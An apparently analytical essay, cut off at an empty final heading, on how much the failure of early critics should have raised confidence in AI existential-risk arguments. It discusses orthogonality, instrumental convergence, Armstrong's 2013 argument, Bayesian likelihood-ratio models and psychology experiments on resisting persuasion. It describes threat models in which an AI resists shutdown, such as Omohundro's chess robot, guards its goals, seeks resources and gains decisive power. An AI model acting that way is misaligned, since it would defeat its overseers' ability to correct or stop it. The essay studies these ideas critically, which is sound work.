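# How the Quality of Early Critics Shaped Confidence in AI Risk Arguments

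## The two arguments and the question of who tested them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems far more capable than people will cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future from humans. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", but the detailed case took shape between about 2006 and 2015, in a small community of writers around the Singularity Institute in California, the website LessWrong and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Members became confident that advanced AI could destroy humanity, partly because they had watched critics try to refute the case and fail.

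How much that failure mattered depends on how good the critics were and which part of the case they attacked. The case relies heavily on two claims.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The orthogonality thesis, named by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The machine might learn geology and optics, raise money and build better sensors to help it count. On Bostrom's account, getting better at planning would not lead it to conclude that it ought to do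 something else.

Bostrom qualified the thesis in ways that are easy to miss. He noted that a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and that an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, he said in a footnote that the claim was only about logical possibility. He did not claim that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine any goal one liked, and the thesis contains no estimate of how often people would build machines with bad goals.

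The distinction between ability and motive is older than its name. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, drew it in a 2006 draft chapter, which Oxford University Press published in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He described what he called the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, in which somebody reasons that a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities and concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This reasoning leaves out whether the superintelligence would want to make them. Yudkowsky gave both optimistic and pessimistic examples of the fallacy, including the arguments that AI will save millions of lives because it could develop new medicines, and that it will wipe humanity out because it could overwhelm all human resistance.

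Instrumental convergence supplies part of that missing step. It is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as survival and resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), written for a conference in March 2008, and the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) has the plainest example, a robot that plays chess. If the robot chooses its actions by how much chess they lead to, it will rank being switched off very low, because it could then play no more chess. It will therefore act to prevent being switched off, even if nobody programmed it to fear death. By the same reasoning, it will look for more computing power and guard its goal against change, since a later version that didn't value chess would play less of it. Bostrom's 2012 list has five such means: survival, keeping one's final goals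 intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

Omohundro and Bostrom made slightly different claims, so an objection that refutes Omohundro's may well fail against Bostrom's. Omohundro expected the drives in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design", unless the designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom wrote that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue the convergent means, and added that the possibility of powerful rivals complicates the reasoning "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". Yudkowsky had already warned readers against making predictions about all possible minds at once.

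### What the two theses leave out

Put together, the theses support a conclusion that is weaker than it sounds:

1. More or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal.
2. Agents with a wide range of final goals would have reason to seek survival, resources and other common means.
3. Therefore a highly intelligent AI could exist whose goal has no place for human welfare, and which has reason to take what humans need.

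Line 3 is about what could exist, and Premise 1 equally allows a superintelligence whose final goal is human welfare, as Bostrom acknowledged. To get from there to a probability, we need to know which machines people will build. His paper has little on that point beyond the remark that a machine that values only the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than a benevolent one. His closing claims are correspondingly modest. He wrote that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share humane values, or that one with a trivial goal will leave human interests alone.

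Anyone who wants to conclude that AI will *probably* be catastrophic has to add at least four more premises:

4. People will build AI systems capable enough for the theses to matter.
5. Those systems will pursue goals, in the sense of choosing their actions across many situations for the sake of some outcome.
6. Their goals will be wrong, meaning that people would suffer badly if the systems achieved them.
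7. The systems will gain decisive power, enough that people can no longer stop or correct them.

The theses bear on some of these premises but don't establish any of them. Orthogonality removes one reason for rejecting premise 6, that a clever enough machine would work out the right values by itself. It leaves open whether engineers who try to instil good goals will succeed. Instrumental convergence gives a system a motive to seek power, but this doesn't establish premise 7, because the system might not succeed.

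Premise 5 is the easiest to overlook. Omohundro put it into his definition when he told the Memphis audience that an intelligent system is one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Given that definition, premise 5 follows from premise 4. But Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, points out that human beings are generally intelligent and do not obviously choose their behaviour to maximise anything. The premise also matters in another of Bostrom's examples, in which an agent with the goal of making just 32 paperclips might still want unlimited resources, because it could always use more of them to check again that it had made 32. That follows only if the agent maximises expected utility however small the gain, and if the extra checking takes away nothing else it values.

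On premise 7, many in the community expected a fast takeoff, in which AI would go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman within days to months. This was disputed from the start. A *Book review* of *The AI Does Not Hate You*, Tom Chivers's account of the community, says a single AI might gain a decisive advantage even without a fast takeoff, but calls that position controversial too.

People who have since tried to write out the whole argument tend to find these extra steps, though they divide them differently. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, mapped the argument of Bostrom's 2014 book and had to add a third claim to the two theses, that an early superintelligence would have the means to take control of every resource on Earth. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six premises, including one about the incentives to build such systems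 and one about how much harder it will be to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates the claim that some systems will have misaligned goals from the claim that some of those systems will seek power. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps*, a recent restatement, lists nearly the same steps as premises 4 to 7.

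Short versions of the argument hide its steps. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reduced it to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) accepts this version as capturing an important part of how many researchers think. It merges premises 4 and 7 into one sentence and omits premises 5 and 6. The argument can still work without them because it concludes only that there is a risk, but it could not show that a catastrophe is probable.

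The probability that several premises all hold is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Someone who fully accepts the two theses and gives each of the four added premises a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at about 66 per cent for the catastrophe. At 70 per cent each the result is 24 per cent, and at 50 per cent each it is about 6. Carlsmith, who took the argument seriously enough to write a long report on it, put the overall chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at roughly 5 per cent. (This multiplication covers only one route to disaster, so it can understate the total risk if there are others.) Reasonable people can therefore agree about orthogonality and instrumental convergence and still differ tenfold about the danger. Even if able critics had spent a decade attacking orthogonality and failed, their failure would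 have supported that thesis but provided little evidence about the rest of the argument.

### The community and its readers

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit, in 2000. It first planned to build a safe superintelligence itself but later turned to studying the dangers, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman worked with the institute, and they wrote a statement of its concerns, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, with Yudkowsky and three others. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and its members included Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Toby Ord.

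Much of the arguing took place on blogs. Overcoming Bias, run by the economist Robin Hanson, was the main venue from 2006, and Hanson and Yudkowsky held a long debate there in late 2008 about how suddenly AI might improve itself. LessWrong took over as the community's home in 2009. The institutions overlapped a good deal. When Bostrom, who was at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the *Superintelligence reading group* met on LessWrong on behalf of MIRI to discuss it. In the session on orthogonality, *Superintelligence 9*, one participant voiced a reasonable worry, writing that, technicalities aside, the thesis "seems so obvious that I worry that I don't understand the counterarguments".

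Acknowledgements give a rough idea of who read the founding texts before publication. Yudkowsky thanked thirteen people for comments and criticism, among them Hanson, both editors of the volume, and the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Bill Hibbard. Bostrom thanked three anonymous referees and nine people by name, including Armstrong and Sandberg from his own institute and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute. Omohundro credited Shulman with an exception to the claim that AIs will preserve their goals. An agent might benefit from visibly adding a taste for retaliation to its goals, as a deterrent. So the texts had critical readers, some of them from outside the two institutes, and at least one insider found a real fault. The lists don't show whether any reader had a serious objection to the case as a whole and pressed it. Outsiders also had no literature to join. Yudkowsky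 wrote that as of January 2006 he knew of no major works on the topic to cite.

### What a strong objection would look like

The opposition could look poor to people who argued that AI was a risk. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled audience members who stood up "red in the face" to shout at him about an idea that his nine-year-old nephew easily explained to friends. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 and later conceded in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that it "didn't go well". He counted Yudkowsky among the smart people who believe things he finds preposterous, but disbelief alone is not an objection. Then again, Omohundro was describing his own opponents, and the people who shouted at him may have had a good point.

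Suppose, though, that the impression was right, and the argument met mostly poor objections for ten years. How much should its survival count in its favour? Poor critics would have failed to refute the argument whether it was sound or flawed. On the other hand, if it had a decisive flaw, one might expect somebody to have found it by then. The weight each consideration deserves depends on who was looking and how hard, and judging that requires a way to grade objections that does not depend on whether the grader likes the conclusion.

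In every exchange below, an objection counts as strong if it targets a premise the argument uses, would make the conclusion less likely if correct, has not already been answered, and rests on relevant knowledge.

An objection can fail any one of these tests. A reader commenting at Econlib (2016), an economics site, called the worry silly because human violence comes from our weakness and our origins in small groups. That may be true of humans, but neither thesis depends on inherited aggression. The sand-counting AI would take resources because they help it count. Yudkowsky reported that people often told him a reliably friendly AI was impossible, since any powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove its makers' constraints. If they were right, the danger would be greater. The proposal to unplug a misbehaving machine had an answer by March 2008, and anyone who raised it later needed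 to address the chess robot example. The Econlib reader also suggested that an AI would leave our atoms alone because harvesting dark matter would yield more. This objection challenges a premise and would be reassuring if true, but nobody knows how to harvest dark matter.

For the third test, a reply should count as an answer only if it addresses the objection as the critic stated it. The test needs this limit because defenders may be tempted to count any reply.

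A comment from the 2014 reading group does much better. The commenter observed that humans, then the only general intelligences, have strong tendencies rather than final goals in Bostrom's sense, and argued that one should check whether a general intelligence can have such a goal before claiming that it could have any final goal whatsoever. This is an objection to premise 5, and it would lower the probability of catastrophe if it succeeded. Someone replied that humans have several inconsistent final goals, which concedes a fair part of the point. The commenter was not a professor, but the tests apply to what critics said, regardless of their standing.

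Three claims are easy to confuse: that the critics were weak, that the believers were overconfident, and that the arguments are wrong. Each needs different evidence. The old exchanges show how good the critics were. Judging whether the believers were overconfident also requires knowing what they inferred from those exchanges. They may have been well calibrated despite weak critics if they drew their confidence from examining the premises and gave the critics' failure little weight. Whether the arguments are right depends mostly on facts about AI systems and the people who build them. Weak criticism is no evidence that an argument is wrong, and an argument can be sound even if its believers are too sure of it. Sceptics can also draw too much confidence from their opponents' poor arguments. Someone who felt sure in 2012 that AI was harmless, because the believers he had met argued badly, had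 tested his own view no better than they had tested theirs.

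## What a failed objection shows: Stuart Armstrong's argument of 2013

In a LessWrong post of July 2013, *The failure of counter-arguments argument*, Stuart Armstrong estimated that 30 per cent of the strength of the case for AI risk came from the argument itself and 70 per cent from the failure of counter-arguments. He added that he would have made the second share larger, but the most prominent people in AI had not yet taken "a really good swing at it".

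Armstrong started from the problem that a persuasive text, whether by Karl Marx, a creationist or Yudkowsky on AI risk, can carry readers away, and even clever readers can miss a subtle flaw or a dubious premise. Readers can check the creationist's claims against experiment and Marx's against later events, but in 2013 neither check was available for AI risk. Armstrong proposed looking instead at what happened when knowledgeable opponents attacked the argument, since they have the expertise to find a flaw and a motive to point it out. If their objections succeed, or if defenders have to keep patching the argument, it is probably flawed. If the objections keep failing, it is probably sound. He thought this was much better evidence than a reader's own failure to find a flaw.

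Armstrong cited only one exchange, over a critique that Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, had published the year before. He and Yudkowsky had both answered it, and he said their answers mostly repeated older points with a different emphasis. He wrote that after a few such exchanges, answering critics became "a kind of paint-by-numbers process". He took this as a sign of the argument's strength. It could also mean that critics kept raising the same few points, or that defenders had a form of reply that would have satisfied them against almost any objection.

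Armstrong justified the inference by conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Anyone who would have become less worried about AI if a critique had succeeded must therefore become more worried when it fails. This is correct, but it establishes only the direction of the change. The size depends on how likely the critic was to find a flaw if one existed.

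### How much one failure is worth

Suppose an argument either has a serious flaw or is sound. If a flaw exists, a critic exposes it with probability *d*, the detection probability, which covers finding the flaw, publishing it and having readers recognise it as a flaw. If no flaw exists, a critic still seems to succeed with probability *e*, because readers sometimes mistake a bad objection for a good one. A critic therefore fails with probability 1 − *e* against a sound argument and 1 − *d* against a flawed one. A single failure multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by the likelihood ratio

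(1 − *e*) / (1 − *d*)

and *n* failures by independent critics multiply them by this ratio to the power *n*.

If *e* is 0.05 and *d* is 0.5, a reader who starts at 50 per cent confidence rises to about 66 per cent when a critic fails, and would have fallen to 9 per cent had the critic succeeded. With the same *e* but a *d* of 0.1, a reader who starts at 50 per cent rises to a little over 51 per cent after a failure and would have fallen to 33 per cent after a success. Both cases obey conservation of expected evidence. The second reader should expect his critic to fail at least nine times in ten whatever the truth is, so he learns very little from a failure.

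Armstrong didn't say what his percentages were percentages of. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their effects add up on a logarithmic scale, and the natural reading is that 70 per cent of the total change in log-odds came from the critics' failures. On that reading, if the argument itself multiplies the odds by 3, the failures multiply them by 3 to the power 7/3, or about 13, and the two together multiply them by about 39. A reader who began at 1 chance in 40 would move to about 7 per cent on the argument alone, and to even odds on both.

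| Detection probability *d* | Factor after ten failures | Failures needed for a factor of 13 | Chance that at least one of ten critics exposes a real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | no number is enough | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | about 47 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 5.6 | about 15 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 21 | about 8 | 97% |
| 0.5 | about 600 | about 4 | 99.9% |

So Armstrong's 70 per cent was not absurd, since four independent critics would justify it if each had an even chance of exposing a flaw. If each critic's chance is only 0.1, it takes about 47 critics. At 0.05, no number is enough, because the critics are then as likely to seem right against a sound argument as against a flawed one. The number needed also rises with how strong the reader thinks the argument is. A reader who thinks the argument itself is worth a factor of 10 has to credit the failed objections with a factor of about 215 to keep Armstrong's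 split, which takes about 99 critics at 0.1 or 8 at 0.5.

### Why good critics can have a low detection probability

A detection probability of 0.1 needn't reflect badly on the critics. Suppose an expert would have a 60% chance of finding the flaw if she studied the argument properly. If there is a 40% chance that she studies it and publishes what she finds, and a 50% chance that readers recognise a good objection, her detection probability is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.12.

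Several people who commented on Armstrong's post thought one or other of these numbers was low. One commenter pointed out that much of the case was available only in inconvenient formats. To understand the argument that human values are complex, and therefore hard to specify, readers had to read about half of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's very long series of essays. The commenter suggested that there might be few good critiques simply because critics lacked usable statements to criticise. The person who replied called this a good point and said that better counter-arguments might yet develop.

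Another commenter complained that Armstrong never said what "the AI risk argument" was. He had linked to a long document by Yudkowsky with no abstract and no clear thesis, so it was unclear which thesis the critics' failures were supposed to strengthen. This matters because the case has several premises and critics seldom attack them all. A reader who is 90 per cent sure of orthogonality, accepts instrumental convergence, and gives each of the four added premises 70 per cent would put the probability of the catastrophe at about 22 per cent. If ten excellent critics, each at 0.5, then attacked orthogonality and failed, he would become practically certain of orthogonality, but his figure for the catastrophe would rise only to 24 per cent.

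A third commenter asked whether Armstrong was assuming that effective criticisms, if they existed, would appear where readers could find them. Armstrong said he was, and that he thought the assumption reasonable. The commenter replied that whoever controls a discussion can let in only bad criticisms. The same problem can arise on LessWrong without deliberate filtering, because people who find an argument silly tend not to spend time on a website devoted to it. Those who stay to argue are therefore an unrepresentative sample of those who disagree.

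Armstrong's inference has the form that logicians call an argument from ignorance. Textbooks have long listed it as a fallacy, with the example that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, defended the form and held that the textbook examples are merely weak. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, compared the ghosts with a drug trial. "No toxic effects appeared, so the drug is not toxic" is also an argument from ignorance, but it is a good one if the trial would have revealed toxic effects. They rate a test by its sensitivity, the chance of a positive result when the drug is toxic, and its selectivity, the chance of a negative result when it isn't. These correspond to *d* and 1 − *e*. The ghost argument is weak because we think our tests have little ability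 to detect ghosts, and because most of us already thought ghosts improbable. A factor of 13 makes a large difference to a reader who starts at 20 per cent, but a reader who starts at one in a million will still find the claim very improbable.

How much the lack of a refutation supports an argument depends on how many people have responded to it. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, imagine somebody who asks the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and learns that Smith hasn't said that he isn't. This is quite good evidence that Smith will come if every other colleague has replied, but it is worth almost nothing if nobody has. By Armstrong's own account the leading AI researchers had mostly not replied, so the fact that none of them had refuted the argument did little to support it.

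A weak objection from an able critic is more informative than silence. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) explained why, using a reference for a mathematics applicant that mentions only his punctuality and smart appearance. If the referee taught him mathematics and wants him to get in, the letter should lower our opinion of him, because the referee would have praised his mathematics if he could. If the referee hardly knows him, the letter tells us nothing either way. Student readers in their study responded roughly this way. A critic's weak objection is informative in the same way only if he knows the subject, wants to refute the argument and is giving his best objection. The last condition often fails. When the economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib in 2019 that mediocre arguments from a brilliant advocate should turn us against his view, one reader replied that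 people hardly ever make their best case for what they believe. They write for friends or for status, or in a few spare minutes.

### Critics who copy and judges who never concede

A large number of failed objections doesn't make up for their poor quality. One of Armstrong's commenters said that he could have a computer generate millions of incoherent critiques of creationism, and that their failure wouldn't change his opinion of creationism. He added that if a hundred experts made the same flawed objection, the evidence from each additional expert would diminish rapidly after the first few. Someone else disagreed, arguing that if a hundred experts all make the same bad objection, they are evidently unable to find a better one.

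Whether that reply works depends on how the hundred arrived at the objection. If each of them searched hard and found only the same poor objection, there have been a hundred searches, but if most of them heard it from a colleague or stopped thinking as soon as it occurred to them, there has been perhaps one. Ten independent critics at 0.5 are worth a factor of about 600. If nine of them just repeat the first, the ten are worth 1.9, and if they form two groups of five that each repeat a leader, they are worth 3.6. Critics who have never met can also share a blind spot. If there is a one in five chance that a flaw, if there is one, is of a kind that people with their training would never notice, their failure can't be worth more than a factor of 5, however many of them there are.

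Somebody also has to decide that an objection has failed, and in the community this was usually a person who already believed the conclusion. When a commenter asked whether the counterarguments were objectively unconvincing or had merely failed to convince him, Armstrong admitted that it was "a judgement call on my part". Others in the thread said that people are slow to accept objections to what they firmly believe. (How far experiments support this is a separate matter, and one commenter warned against the best-known finding.)

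In the model, if a judge would accept no objection at all, *d* and *e* are both zero and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so he learns nothing from failed objections, however many critics try. If he would accept one in ten of the objections that an impartial reader would accept, *d* for the ten critics falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and *e* falls to 0.005. The likelihood ratio from their failure is then about 1.6 instead of 600.

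Hardly anyone thinks he is such a judge, but giving the possibility some weight is enough to limit the evidence. A believer who sees a one in ten chance that he would have rejected every objection regardless of its merits can never get more than a factor of 10 from the critics' failure. With ten critics at 0.5, he gets about 6. Both figures are below the 13 that Armstrong's split requires when the argument itself is worth 3. One commenter warned that the method is least reliable for people who hold the belief strongly, since a convinced creationist could use it too. The person who replied agreed that this was an issue.

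The thread also mentioned a partial remedy. Someone with no view on the matter, and therefore no position to defend, can go through the argument, the objection and the reply, and then judge whether the reply worked.

### Severe tests

Karl Popper held that a hypothesis earns its standing by surviving stringent attempts to refute it, not merely by agreeing with the evidence. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has spent several decades making this idea precise. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, requires that a hypothesis agree with the data and that it would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. Mayo (2004) put the same idea in terms of errors, saying that not detecting an error is a good indication that it is absent if we would very probably have detected it had it been present.

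The last column of the table gives the relevant probability for ten critics. With *d* at 0.5, a flawed argument would almost never get past all ten. At 0.1, it would do so about one time in three. In *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014), Mayo also describes a kind of test that provides almost no evidence, because somebody was always going to find a way to read the data as agreeing with the hypothesis. Paint-by-numbers replies raise the same worry. Armstrong counted continual patching as a sign of a bad argument, but a patch can be hard to distinguish from the same argument "with a different emphasis", particularly for the person who wrote the reply.

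Mayo distrusts likelihood ratios, partly for a reason that bears on the model above. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, and she thinks it can make evidence look strong when somebody has picked the data to fit. If a hundred critics attack a flawed argument, each with a 0.5 chance of finding the flaw, about fifty will fail, so a believer who wants ten failures to cite can find them. A Bayesian can answer that the evidence here is "a believer was able to name ten failures", which is almost certain whether or not the argument is sound, so the ratio is close to 1. That seems right, but it means that anyone using the model has to know how the critics were selected. Another reader at Econlib suspected that people are tempted, consciously or not, to engage with their dumbest opponents for reassurance.

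Her other reason is that the two hypotheses may not cover all the possibilities. She discusses an example from *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022). One white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so it gives overwhelming support to the rival claim that 90 per cent of them are white, though it has hardly tested that claim. Similarly, defeating a particular objection favours "the argument is sound" over "the argument fails for this reason", but doesn't test whether the argument fails for some other reason. One of Armstrong's commenters said nearly the same, that one weak counterargument doesn't rule out a stronger one in the same region.

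Van Dongen and colleagues think Mayo neglects how much a hypothesis rules out, which mattered to Popper. A forecast of rain on three named days next month rules out more, and so is riskier, than a forecast of some rain in Amsterdam next year. Popper's examples of theories that could accommodate anything were psychoanalysis and Marxism. Bostrom stated orthogonality as a claim about what is logically possible. Such a modest claim is more likely to be true and hard to refute, so its survival is less impressive than that of a definite forecast would be.

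Long before Popper, Mill (1859) wrote in *On Liberty* that our best-warranted beliefs rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". Armstrong's argument is close to this, but Mill was more cautious about what follows. He thought that if nobody takes up the invitation, or somebody does and fails, we are "far enough from certainty still", although we have done what we can and may act on the belief. Mill treats these two cases together, which is harmless for his purpose of defending free discussion. They are very different for somebody assigning a probability, because if no able person has taken up the invitation, the probability that a flaw would have been detected is near zero.

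Mill also insisted that one has to hear opposing views in their most persuasive form, "from persons who actually believe them", and not just from one's own teachers with the refutations attached. A reader who knew Karnofsky's critique only through the replies to it had not met this requirement.

### When failure shows that the problem is hard

Physicists sometimes reason as Armstrong did. From the 1980s they were confident that the Higgs mechanism was right, long before an experiment could confirm it, largely because nobody had found another theory that accounted for the data. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, asked whether such confidence can be rational. They assumed that scientists don't know how many alternative theories would fit the data equally well. If there are few, scientists are less likely to find one, and their existing theory is more likely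 to be right. From a few assumptions of this kind, they proved that a failure to find alternatives raises the probability that the theory's predictions are correct. The proof holds for anyone who isn't already certain that there are infinitely many alternatives.

The theorem doesn't fix the amount, and Dawid and colleagues were frank about the difficulty. A failed search is also evidence that the problem is too hard for the people searching, and it may support that explanation more than it supports the theory. (Their proof assumes that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives, but *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) shows that the result holds without this.)

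The same thing happens with critics. So far *d* has been a known number, but in practice nobody knows how good the critics are. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that *d* is 0.5 for all ten critics and that it is 0.1 for all ten. Their failure is then worth only about 3.4, far less than the average of 600 and 1.7. Good critics would almost certainly have exposed a flaw, so if there is a flaw, the critics were almost certainly weak, and ten weak critics could easily have missed it. To get much more than 3.4, the reader needs a separate reason to believe the critics were good.

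In science, a track record can sometimes give reason to believe that a theory has few alternatives. If a research programme has repeatedly produced theories that later passed their tests, its members were probably right about how few alternatives there were. Philosophers still dispute how much this helps. Vasudev Menon (2019), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objected that the argument has real force only if one tunes one's prior beliefs about the number of alternatives in an implausible way. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field. Dawid and colleagues had already doubted that the argument could give measurable support in philosophy, since "philosophical theories do not have a record of empirical testing". The AI risk argument of 2013 also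 had no confirmed predecessors, and nobody had checked whether its critics were good at finding flaws in such arguments.

This makes checking an argument directly look better than Armstrong allowed. One commenter asked sarcastically whether a reader of Svante Arrhenius, the chemist who predicted global warming from carbon dioxide, should ignore the paper and study its reception. The commenter thought it better to look for mistakes in the mathematics and check the important assumptions, since people can fake the signs of having repelled criticism and a reader who never examines the argument can't tell. The reply was "Your own brainpower is overrated," because a large group of experts is more likely to find a flaw than one reader is, which is true when such a group has examined the argument.

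### Experts who remain unconvinced

The first commenter to reply to Armstrong argued that if experts' failure to refute an argument is evidence for it, then the fact that they remain unconvinced is evidence against it. Others in the thread largely accepted this, and it follows from conservation of expected evidence. We would believe the argument more if all the experts were convinced, so we have to believe it somewhat less while they aren't.

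The size of this effect also depends on how closely the experts have studied the argument. Suppose a sound argument would convince 30 per cent of the experts who study it and a flawed one 10 per cent. Each expert who studies the argument and remains unconvinced multiplies the odds that it is sound by 0.7/0.9, so ten of them divide the odds by about 12. That would cancel nearly all of Armstrong's factor of 13. If the experts have only heard a summary, the chances of convincing them might be 2 per cent and 1 per cent, and ten unconvinced experts would divide the odds by only about 1.1. Experts whom no argument would move also have little effect on the odds, a point one commenter raised by asking whether a good argument would convince an expert creationist that he is wrong.

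A believer can therefore discount the experts' disbelief by saying that they have never looked at the argument properly, which was often fair in 2013. But to be consistent, the believer must also discount their failed objections. A professor who dismissed the argument with the first thought that came to him did not seriously test it, so his failure to refute it should count for about as little as his disbelief.

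One commenter in the thread was particularly worried by experts who had really grappled with the arguments and still rejected them, but could think of only one, Robin Hanson, which suggests there had been few serious opponents. If Hanson had an even chance of exposing any flaw, and if his objections did fail, the odds that the arguments are sound rise by a factor of 1.9. To reach a factor of 13, a reader would need about 36 more independent critics whose objections also failed, each with a 0.1 probability of detecting a flaw.

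## Experiments on how resisting an argument changes confidence

The likelihood ratio shows how much a failed objection should change a reader's confidence. Since 1961, psychologists have measured how resisting an argument actually affects people's beliefs. The effect on their confidence depends heavily on how good they think the argument was, and experimenters have changed that impression while keeping the argument's wording the same.

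### Inoculation

William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis ran the first of these experiments in 1961 on cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people seldom hear anyone attack them. Students read weak counterarguments with refutations for some truisms, supporting arguments for others, and nothing for the rest. A few days later they read strong attacks on the truisms, and their belief fell least in those for which they had already read refutations of objections. McGuire compared this to a vaccine, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for a real one, and the idea became known as inoculation theory.

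The original paper gave few statistics, so Fransen, Mollen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Sixty Years Later* (2023) with 679 students at three Dutch universities. The truisms were that antibiotics have greatly benefited mankind and that investing in education is very important. Two to seven days after the first session, the students read an essay attacking each truism. On a 15-point scale, belief fell by 2.22 points among students who had read nothing beforehand, by 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments, and by 1.40 among those who had read objections along with their refutations (the inoculated students). For the antibiotics truism alone, belief did not fall reliably less among inoculated students than among unprepared ones. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which Fransen and colleagues use as a benchmark, found that inoculation had an average advantage of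 about 0.4 standard deviations over no preparation and 0.2 over supporting arguments.

The treatment does not depend on the belief being true. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested 168 students at the University of Illinois on four health truisms. One was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend. A community that keeps refuting poor objections could likewise become harder to persuade with a good one, whether or not the community's beliefs are true.

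The same experiment suggests that the protection can be limited to arguments people have already seen refuted. Belief averaged 12.44 out of 15 without an attack, and 9.94 when unprepared students read one. Students who had first read refutations of the same arguments averaged 12.16 after the attack. When the attack used new arguments, students prepared in the same way averaged 9.96, about the same as the unprepared students. McGuire's other experiments had found some protection against new arguments, though less than against familiar ones. Students who read only supporting arguments had the highest confidence before any attack, 13.48, but belief after an attack was only about 10.5. McGuire thought that people defend their beliefs mainly by avoiding counterarguments, which leaves them very confident but easy to persuade otherwise.

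Unlike these students, believers in AI risk had heard objections from the start. By 2013 they had plenty of practice answering the proposal to unplug the machine. If McGuire's results apply to them, that practice would have helped the next time somebody proposed it, but might have helped little against an objection they had never heard.

### Certainty after a successful defence

An argument can change how sure a person is that their opinion is correct without changing the opinion itself. Psychologists call this sureness attitude certainty. In a telephone survey that John Bassili published in 1996, people who were more certain of their opinions were less swayed by a counterargument, and their opinions changed less over two weeks.

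Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty asked in 2002 whether resisting an argument raises certainty. They describe the experiments in a chapter of Knowles and Linn (2004), *Resistance and Persuasion*. Undergraduates read a case for requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate, and had to list counterarguments. The researchers told some of them that these were the strongest arguments the university had, and others that the arguments were weak. Both groups read the same text. A control group read an unrelated article.

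Opinions of the exam were about the same in all three groups, so the message had persuaded hardly anyone. Average certainty was 5.10 in the control group, 4.33 among students who thought they had resisted weak arguments, and 6.16 among those who thought they had resisted strong ones. Only the last group differed reliably from the control group, by a little over half a standard deviation. In a second experiment the three averages were 4.83, 4.78 and 5.39. The students' counterarguments did not differ in number or quality, so the difference lay in what they concluded from having resisted.

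The extra certainty also helped students resist a later message. About 15 minutes after the first message, students in another experiment read a second one with new arguments for the exam. Those who believed they had resisted a strong first message held their position, while those who believed they had resisted a weak one moved as far as the control group. In two later experiments, students who argued against a message became more certain when it appeared to come from an expert, but not when the source seemed to have little expertise.

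*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023), a newer paper by psychologists at Iowa State University, reports two experiments that support part of this. In the first, 241 students who favoured drug tests for welfare recipients read a message against the tests, labelled either strong or weak. A computer then gave them invented feedback about the thoughts they had written down. Among students told they had refuted the message very well, certainty was 7.0 out of 9 if the label was "strong" and 6.12 if it was "weak", a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. Among students told they had supported their own opinion well, the label made almost no difference. The second experiment, with 287 participants and a different topic, produced the same pattern. Neither experiment included a group that read no message, so the strong label may have raised certainty or the weak label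 may have lowered it.

### Poor defences and failed attacks

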